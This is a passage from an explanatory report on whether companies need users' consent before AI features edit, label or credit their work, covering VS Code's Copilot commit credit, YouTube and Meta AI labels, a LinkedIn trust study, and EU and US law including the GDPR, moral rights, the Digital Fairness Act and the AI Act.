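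Several commenters suspected that the line was advertising. One compared it to the "Sent from my iPhone" signature that iPhones add to emails, and another guessed that Microsoft wanted more commits with Copilot's name on them as proof that people use AI. According to Windows Central, developers had accused Microsoft earlier in 2026 of putting advertisements into pull requests, the pages where programmers ask a project to accept their changes. Microsoft called the insertions tips. There is no direct evidence that Microsoft chose the new default for publicity, but if it wanted only to disclose AI use, it could have written "AI-assisted" without naming its product. The name is of limited use to reviewers because it doesn't identify which of Copilot's underlying models wrote the code.

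### Whether a correct credit still needs consent

Some programmers would still not want the line even if Microsoft had fixed the bug and made it appear only when Copilot had written a good part of the commit. In the Hacker News thread, one developer said he felt exposed when the AI tool Claude marked his commits. He had told it to stop and rewritten the history of the commits it had helped with. Someone replied that the marks were "a great feature" because people should be able to recognise projects made largely by AI. A poster in *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, a thread on the FreeBSD forums, wondered whether some of the people complaining had been hiding their use of AI.

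The best argument for consent is that a commit message is the author's own statement, so readers assume the author chose to include Copilot's line. The earlier argument that people should not have to answer for words they did not choose applies even when the words are true. A journalist would object if her word processor added "I drafted this in a hurry" to her article, even if that were accurate.

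But other people rely on the history. A volunteer who maintains a popular program may want to check AI-written code more closely, or refuse it. An employer may have promised a client not to use AI on its code. If the author can remove the credit silently, these people lose information they could reasonably expect to have.

Projects and employers have a better claim to require disclosure than Microsoft does. A project can make disclosure a condition of accepting code, and a contributor who dislikes the condition can work on something else. An employer can write the same rule into its policies. Microsoft only makes the editor, and the maintainers of most projects never asked it to enforce disclosure. Microsoft could instead make it easy for projects to require the credit. One commenter in the Hacker News thread posted a line for a project's settings file that turns the credit off, and a team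 could use the same file to turn it on. Programmers who then joined the project would be accepting the credit as one of its rules, so there would be little need for a separate request from VS Code.

For everyone else, VS Code could put the line in the message box before the user finishes the commit, so the author could see it and correct or delete it. This would take almost no time, because programmers have to look at the message anyway. Some would delete a true credit, but they would do so deliberately, and they would be breaking the project's rules if it required disclosure. In April, programmers did not know the credit was in their commits, whether it was true or false.

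### Labels that authors cannot refuse

Letting the author make the final decision about a label works badly when readers need protection from that author. Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic footage that they made or substantially altered with AI. If they don't, YouTube can add a label itself, and creators can't remove it if YouTube is highly confident that AI was involved. Some governments also require labels on AI content.

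An opt-in label can't warn viewers about the AI videos most likely to mislead them. Suppose 100 realistic videos were made with AI. The creators of 60 don't mind saying so, and the creators of the other 40 want viewers to think the footage is real. If creators have to turn the label on, at most the first 60 videos get it. An opt-out label would also cover a few videos whose honest creators would have forgotten to turn it on, but the creators of the other 40 would switch it off. They would also answer "no" to a prompt asking whether to add the label.

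If only honest creators label their AI videos, the unlabelled ones may even become more convincing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Fabian Pawelczyk and colleagues in which labels on AI-generated content led people to judge nearby unlabelled content as more authentic. Viewers who are used to seeing labels on AI videos may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real.

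Disclosure sometimes has to override the author's consent, but the case for it depends on what readers would lose without it. A fake video of a flood could send people to the wrong place, whereas colleagues lose no useful information when a programmer hides that AI suggested a comma. The reason for YouTube's disclosure rule therefore doesn't justify requiring a credit for every small AI suggestion.

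### Errors in compulsory labels

A false label does more harm when the author can't remove it. In 2024, Meta began labelling pictures "Made with AI" on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, relying partly on markers that editing software stores in image files. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs they had only retouched. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, said the label stayed on one of his pictures even though he had unticked it. He suspected a cropping tool had triggered it.

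The markers were often accurate, since an AI tool had been used on the file, but the wording "Made with AI" led people to think a computer had invented the scene. VS Code's credit for a corrected typo misled people in the same way. In July 2024 Meta acknowledged that minor retouching could trigger the label and changed it to "AI info". For pictures that AI had only edited, it moved the label into a menu in September. The changes were fairer to photographers but made the information easier for everyone else to miss.

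Detection errors are a separate problem. Even with a good detector, a large share of the labels can be false. Suppose a platform checks a million videos, of which 5% are AI-made, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It labels 45,000 AI videos and 9,500 real ones, so about one label in six is false. If only 1% of the videos are AI-made, it labels 9,000 AI videos and 9,900 real ones, so more than half of the labels are false.

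A platform can reduce false labels by adding a label only when it is very sure. Suppose that in the first example a stricter detector wrongly flags 0.1% of real videos but catches only 60% of AI ones. It would falsely label 950 real videos, about 3% of all its labels, and miss 20,000 AI videos. YouTube's high-confidence rule probably makes a similar trade. But the 950 creators would be in the worst position, because the platform would be confident in its mistake and they could not remove the label themselves. They would need a person to review their evidence, such as the original camera file, while people were still watching the video.

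Microsoft had an easier task than YouTube or Meta because VS Code itself inserted Copilot's suggestions. It could have kept a record of them and didn't have to guess from the finished code whether AI had written it. VS Code still credited Copilot for work people had done alone. Companies that have to judge from the finished work should expect to make more mistakes, so they should have a way to correct labels before making them compulsory.

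### How AI and AI labels affect readers

How much a false label hurts an author, and how much a missing one misleads a reader, depends on how people use the information. Joos and colleagues studied half of this question. They took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020, when AI was unlikely to have been involved, and had two AI models rewrite each post using four instructions, which produced 48 altered posts. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three rewritten posts without knowing that AI was involved, then reviewed the same posts and judged whether a human alone had written each one.

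None of the posts had a label, so the study measures the effect of AI rewriting without disclosure. The rewriting had almost no average effect. On a five-point scale, participants rated the rewritten posts 0.016 points more trustworthy and 0.013 points more transparent, and neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for trust runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely, at least for posts like these.

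Participants also couldn't reliably tell which posts AI had rewritten. They were right in 49.1% of their judgements, wrong in 37.7% and undecided in the rest. They recognised 67.3% of the originals but only 43.0% of the rewritten posts, mainly because they assumed a human author when they were unsure. Telling the AI to avoid sounding like AI didn't help hide it. Participants spotted 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% after a plain request to "refine" the post. They had been asked to look for AI, so people scrolling through a real feed would probably notice it less often and depend on the author or the platform to tell them.

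One instruction told the AI to add an idea that was not in the original post. Participants rated these posts nearly a quarter of a point higher for both trust and transparency than the ones it had only refined. They could not have known that the AI had made up the extra idea and that no author had checked it. An invented, unchecked idea is a much better reason for a label than corrected grammar. Amazon's AI may have done something similar when it called the water bottle ideal for the gym.

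Research on labels has produced mixed results. Joos and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Participants who thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles trusted hosts less when a label said the host had used an AI writing assistant. The effect disappeared when participants believed AI had written all the profiles. In a larger 2024 experiment by Fan Li and Ya Yang, an "AI-generated" label did not significantly change how accurate or credible people found the content, whether or not AI had written it.

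The Airbnb result is the more worrying one for programmers, because a commit history is usually a mixture too. If only some commits name Copilot, a reviewer may trust those less, including any that a person wrote alone. But none of these experiments involved code, and a reviewer can run a program to see whether it works, while an Airbnb guest can't test a host's promises that way. The profiles also belonged to strangers, and colleagues who have worked with a programmer for years may pay little attention to a Copilot credit, or may be more surprised by it.

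In the LinkedIn study, participants who said they judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated the rewritten ones lower. This is only a correlation, and the effect was small, but it fits the Airbnb result, where people who were thinking about AI were also less trusting. A label makes everyone think about AI, including readers who would otherwise have judged the post by its content.

The design of a label may therefore matter as much as whether there is one. Joos and colleagues cite studies in which people's reactions depended on how a label looked and how much detail it gave, and they argue that correcting grammar and generating a whole post should not be disclosed in the same way. They distinguish four levels of AI involvement: helping with ideas before the author writes, changing the form of a draft, adding content to it, and producing most of the text from a short request. A label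 that named the level would not have overstated the AI's role for photographers who had cropped a picture or programmers who had accepted a suggested comma. It would also be harder to apply automatically, because the company would have to know what the AI had contributed, not just that someone had used it.

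## What the law requires

Neither the EU nor the US has a general law requiring companies to ask before their AI edits, annotates or credits a user's work. Several laws cover parts of the question, and which ones apply depends on whether the work identifies a person, who created it, what the company told users and how much the AI changed. European law gives users more grounds to object than US law, but in either place a company can sometimes turn a feature on by default.

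### Consent under the GDPR

The GDPR covers information about identifiable people, and its definition of processing includes "alteration". An app that retouches Marta's portrait is therefore processing her personal data and needs one of six legal grounds. One is consent, which Article 4(11) defines as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what someone wants, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. According to the law's preamble, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity are not consent.

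The EU's Court of Justice applied this definition in its 2019 Planet49 ruling. Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany, and its entry form had a box already ticked to allow advertising cookies. The court held that people who left the box ticked had not consented, because they might not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box. For the same reason, Tinder could not use its keep rate to prove consent under the GDPR.

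Opt-out and approval by silence fail this test. Opt-in and prompted choices can pass it if users know what they are agreeing to and can refuse without losing the service. Users must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

### Grounds other than consent

A company that can't show consent may be able to rely on another legal ground, which allows processing that is necessary to carry out its contract with the user. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that this ground covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the contract. A photo service has to resize a picture to display it on a phone, but it doesn't have to straighten the user's teeth, so retouching would rarely qualify.

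"Legitimate interests" is a more promising ground for a company that wants an opt-out design. The company must have a lawful interest, need the processing to pursue it, and be able to show that the user's interests don't outweigh its own. Users can object, but the company doesn't have to ask them first. A dating app might argue that clearer photos help people find matches. Marta could reply that the app didn't need to publish the edit, because it could have shown her a preview. She could also say that people who upload a portrait don't expect the app to change their teeth. Her argument is much stronger against a changed face than against a small brightness correction.

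Courts sometimes accept opt-out on this ground. In 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adults who had not objected. The case concerned training, so it is only a rough guide to AI features that change users' work.

Under Article 25 of the GDPR, a company may by default process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. How this applies to AI edits depends on how the company defines that purpose. If the purpose is to display a user's profile, retouching the photo is unnecessary and should be off by default, but if the purpose is to "improve photo quality", the company can say that retouching is necessary by definition. A regulator could reject a purpose worded to fit a feature, but Article 25 doesn't specify how narrow a purpose has to be.

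Regulators enforce the article. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly for making children's accounts public by default. That decision concerned who could see children's posts, not changes to the posts.

The GDPR protects a work only if it is personal data. The Court of Justice interprets the term broadly, and ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data. Marta's beach photos may well count too, since they are linked to her account and show where she has been. The title of a water bottle listing, written by staff at a large manufacturer, almost certainly doesn't. Many of Amazon's sellers therefore can't use the GDPR to object to a new title.

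### The author's right to object

Copyright law protects some works that data protection law doesn't. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to claim authorship and to object to changes that would harm their "honor or reputation". Authors keep these "moral rights" even after selling the copyright. The rights cover only works original enough for copyright, which excludes most product titles. They belong to the person who made the work, so if Marta's sister took Marta's profile photo, her sister holds the moral rights in it.

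France goes further than the treaty. An author's right to respect for their name and work lasts forever there, and the author can't sign it away. In 1991 France's highest civil court sided with the heirs of the American director John Huston, who objected to a colourised version of his black-and-white film *The Asphalt Jungle*. Colourisation used new technology to change the film's look but not its story, so it is a fairly close parallel to AI enhancement. But Huston's film was plainly an original work, whereas a French court might find that a hurried selfie involved too few creative choices to count as one.

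Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an author can object to a treatment of a work only if it distorts or mutilates the work or otherwise harms the author's honour or reputation. Authors usually have to assert their right to be named before they can rely on it, and they can waive both rights. Neither right applies to computer programs, so a British programmer could not have relied on them when VS Code falsely credited Copilot.

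The US Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 protects very few of the works that people post online. It covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs made for exhibition. Each must be a single copy or part of a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200. The act excludes electronic publications, so it does not cover a profile photo on an app.

American authors can sometimes use ordinary copyright instead, because it includes the right to make new versions of a work. In 1976 a US appeals court sided with the comedy group Monty Python against the broadcaster ABC, finding that ABC probably had no permission to cut the group's programmes as heavily as it did. Online platforms avoid this problem by asking users for much wider permission.

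### Permission in the terms of service

YouTube's US terms have long allowed the company to "prepare derivative works" from what people upload, in connection with its service. A derivative work is a new version of an existing work, and a sharpened Short could qualify. In *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, Koskie (2025) criticised YouTube for editing videos without telling creators, but thought the edits were "likely within its legal rights as a platform". Koskie's view is plausible under US copyright law, though no court has endorsed it in that dispute.

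A user who grants a copyright licence hasn't necessarily consented for other legal purposes. Under the GDPR, a request for consent in a written document must be clearly distinguishable from everything else in it, so a broad clause in the terms isn't consent to AI edits. Under California's privacy law, accepting general terms of use isn't consent either. In 2018, a Paris court struck down Twitter's content licence because it was too vague about which content and uses it covered. Even a precise licence could not remove a French author's moral rights. A British user might lose theirs if the terms contained a waiver, though a court could find the waiver unfair to consumers.

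EU law also allows a company to change a continuing digital service only for a valid reason given in the contract, and the company must tell its customers about the change. If the change leaves a consumer more than slightly worse off, the company must give them advance notice and a chance to end the contract. A company that began retouching old photos without notice could break this rule. But the right to end the contract is of limited use to someone who wants to keep the app and turn off one feature.

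### Manipulative design in the EU

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through the design of their interfaces. The Act's preamble gives the example of default settings that are very hard to change. A platform can still turn a feature on by default, but it risks breaking this rule if it hides the setting that turns it off.

The ban applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. An interface for refusing edits to a portrait involves personal data, so a regulator would probably have to use the GDPR.

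On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would close much of this gap. It would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and its ban on manipulative design would cover every business with an online interface. It is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

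The proposal lists ten banned practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, includes pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups among them, and reports that fines could reach 6% of a company's global turnover. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, the list also covers making it deliberately complicated to refuse and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. These bans could cover some of the obstacles that Kraczon and Sherman found, as well as "maybe later" buttons.

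The Commission also had to choose between opt-in and opt-out for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. It considered requiring companies to leave them off by default, but settled on requiring an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that its concerns included disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

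In Ströbele Romero's *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, defends the choice by saying that many adults like some of these features, including the daily "streaks" in language apps. She wants the switch to be "very visible". Katarina Barley, a member of the European Parliament, wants the features off by default. Another member, Kim van Sparrentak, fears the switch will become a new cookie banner.

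Among people who answered the Commission's consultation and supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred opt-in. The figure probably overstates public support for opt-in, because this group already favoured regulation. Even if the proposal becomes law, its off switch won't generally help people who dislike AI edits, because a retouched photo doesn't encourage compulsive use.

The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, describe as confirming how lawyers have come to interpret the existing directive. This means that a company may break consumer law if it misleads people into staying with an app, for example by concealing its AI edits. People who keep using the app do not thereby agree to those edits.

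### Consent and defaults in US law

State privacy laws in the US mostly allow companies to use ordinary personal data unless people object, and they focus on data sales and targeted advertising. Several define consent much as the GDPR does, but that definition applies only when a law requires consent. California comes closest to requiring consent for unexpected edits. Its regulations require consent when a company uses personal information in a way that is neither what people would reasonably expect nor compatible with the original purpose.

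*Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (Zimmeck, 2026) examines when state law treats a default as a user's own choice. Its subject is browser signals that tell websites not to sell someone's data. Colorado doesn't allow browsers that come pre-installed on a device to send such a signal by default. Under the state's Rule 5.04, using such a browser is not in itself an "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice". In California, however, people can make the choice by picking a product designed for privacy.

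Advertisers made the same argument as Colorado in a dispute over an earlier signal, Do Not Track. After Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default, an advertising industry body told companies they did not have to honour signals set by browser makers. Mozilla left the signal off in Firefox because it wanted the setting to reflect the user's choice. A company that agreed with the advertisers could hardly treat inaction as consent to its own AI edits.

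Zimmeck proposes that regulators ask what customers reasonably expect, given how a company markets its product. In his view, if Apple advertises Safari as protecting privacy, people who use it have chosen a browser that sends the signal. By the same reasoning, someone who downloads a camera app advertised for smoothing skin has probably chosen smoothing, even if it is on by default. Few Tinder users would have expected a dating app to edit their photos.

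He also argues that Colorado's rule could force Apple to break federal law, because a browser that failed to protect privacy by default would contradict Apple's advertising. Apple might avoid that conflict by asking customers to turn the signal on or by advertising Safari more carefully. But his test has an advantage over a rule based only on clicks, because it considers why people chose the product.

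Federal law bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect what they do. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. Neither test requires opt-in consent. A company is fairly safe if it announces its AI edits truthfully and lets people refuse them beforehand, but editing first and explaining later is riskier. Knodel and colleagues note that the FTC has raised concerns about companies quietly changing their terms to allow AI training on users' data.

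The FTC applied the deception test in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company. It alleged that Everalbum had told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned it on, though it was on by default for most users. The settlement required Everalbum to get express consent before using face recognition and to delete models it had built from users' photos. The FTC's case depended on that statement being false, so it doesn't establish that every AI feature must be off by default.

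### Marking and banning AI changes

The EU's AI Act regulates AI changes to a work whether or not the work is personal data. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains that the duty doesn't cover tools that assist with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unaltered. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

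The Commission adopted guidelines on these duties in July 2026. The table applies the guidelines to the kinds of change that AI features make. It uses summaries from *EU AI Act update*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and, for photos, *The EU's Final AI-Label Rules Are Here* (2026), by the photography site PhotoWorkout.

| AI change | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| Exposure, colour, cropping, noise reduction or minor retouching | No |
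| Replacing a sky, or adding or removing real elements | Yes |
| Captions and image descriptions | No |
| Translations | No |
| Source code | No |

It is less clear whether the duty covers dubbing. Translations are exempt, but Paul Weiss notes that the duty could cover voice cloners, and some of YouTube's dubs imitate the speaker's voice. Source code is also exempt, so this duty did not require Microsoft to credit Copilot.

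Article 50 also requires businesses that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose them to viewers. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, according to heise's *AI Transparency*, which covers a draft of the guidelines. None of these duties requires a company to get the author's permission. A company can therefore comply fully and still edit Marta's photo and add a mark to it without asking her.

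Since December 2, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher. A setting that is on by default can't provide that consent. The ban protects the person in the image, who may not have made it, and doesn't cover ordinary retouching.

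### Few rulings on AI edits

The disputes over YouTube's Shorts, Tinder's photos and Meta's Muse Image ended or died down when the companies paused or changed their features. Press and legal accounts of them report no ruling by a court or regulator on whether the companies needed consent, though a less publicised case may exist. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) describes a growing expectation that companies will offer "genuine opt-in mechanisms", but cites no statute or case that requires them.

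In January 2026 the European Commission and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened investigations into X after people used Grok to make sexual images of others from their photos. Those investigations concern more serious alterations, made by people to photos of others, so they may not clarify when a company can improve a user's own picture by default.

Older disputes over automatic edits offer little guidance either. Koskie recalls that some TikTok users found a beauty filter on their posts in 2021, and that new iPhones smoothed people's skin in photos in 2018 until Apple called the smoothing a bug and reversed it. When a company fixes a feature quickly, courts have less reason to decide whether it was lawful.

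### One profile photo under both systems

Suppose Marta uploads a selfie to a dating app. The app brightens the picture and straightens her teeth, puts the new version on her profile, and only then notifies her. She can restore the original with one tap. The app's terms allow it to modify her content, and its help page says the tool doesn't change facial features.

If she lives in France, the app can't treat her silence as consent under the GDPR. It would probably rely on legitimate interests, which might justify brightening her selfie but would be hard to defend for changing her teeth. She could object to further edits and demand that the app correct an inaccurate picture of her. If the app compares her face in the two versions to confirm her identity, it may also be processing biometric data, which usually requires explicit consent. French moral rights could help her too, if a court considered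 the selfie original enough for copyright protection. Under the AI Act, brightening needs no mark, but changing her teeth probably goes beyond standard editing and so would need one. The app might also have to tell viewers about the changed teeth if the result counts as a deepfake.

If she lives in California, copyright law is unlikely to help her, because she gave the app a licence and the Visual Artists Rights Act doesn't cover her selfie. She has a better argument under the state's privacy regulations, since people don't reasonably expect a dating app to change their teeth. The FTC could call the help page deceptive if it was likely to mislead users about something that mattered to them. An unfairness case would be harder to win, because the agency would have to prove substantial injury and one tap restores the photo. In Illinois, where companies need a written release before they scan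 someone's face, the identity check could cause the app more legal trouble than the edit.

If the app had only brightened the photo, told Marta beforehand and given her an easy way to refuse, turning the feature on by default would probably be lawful in California and defensible in France. The new teeth make consent much more important in both places, but Marta could enforce her rights more easily in France, where she could complain to the data protection authority and sue for compensation. In California, she would have to persuade a regulator to act on an unwanted edit, because the state's privacy law lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.
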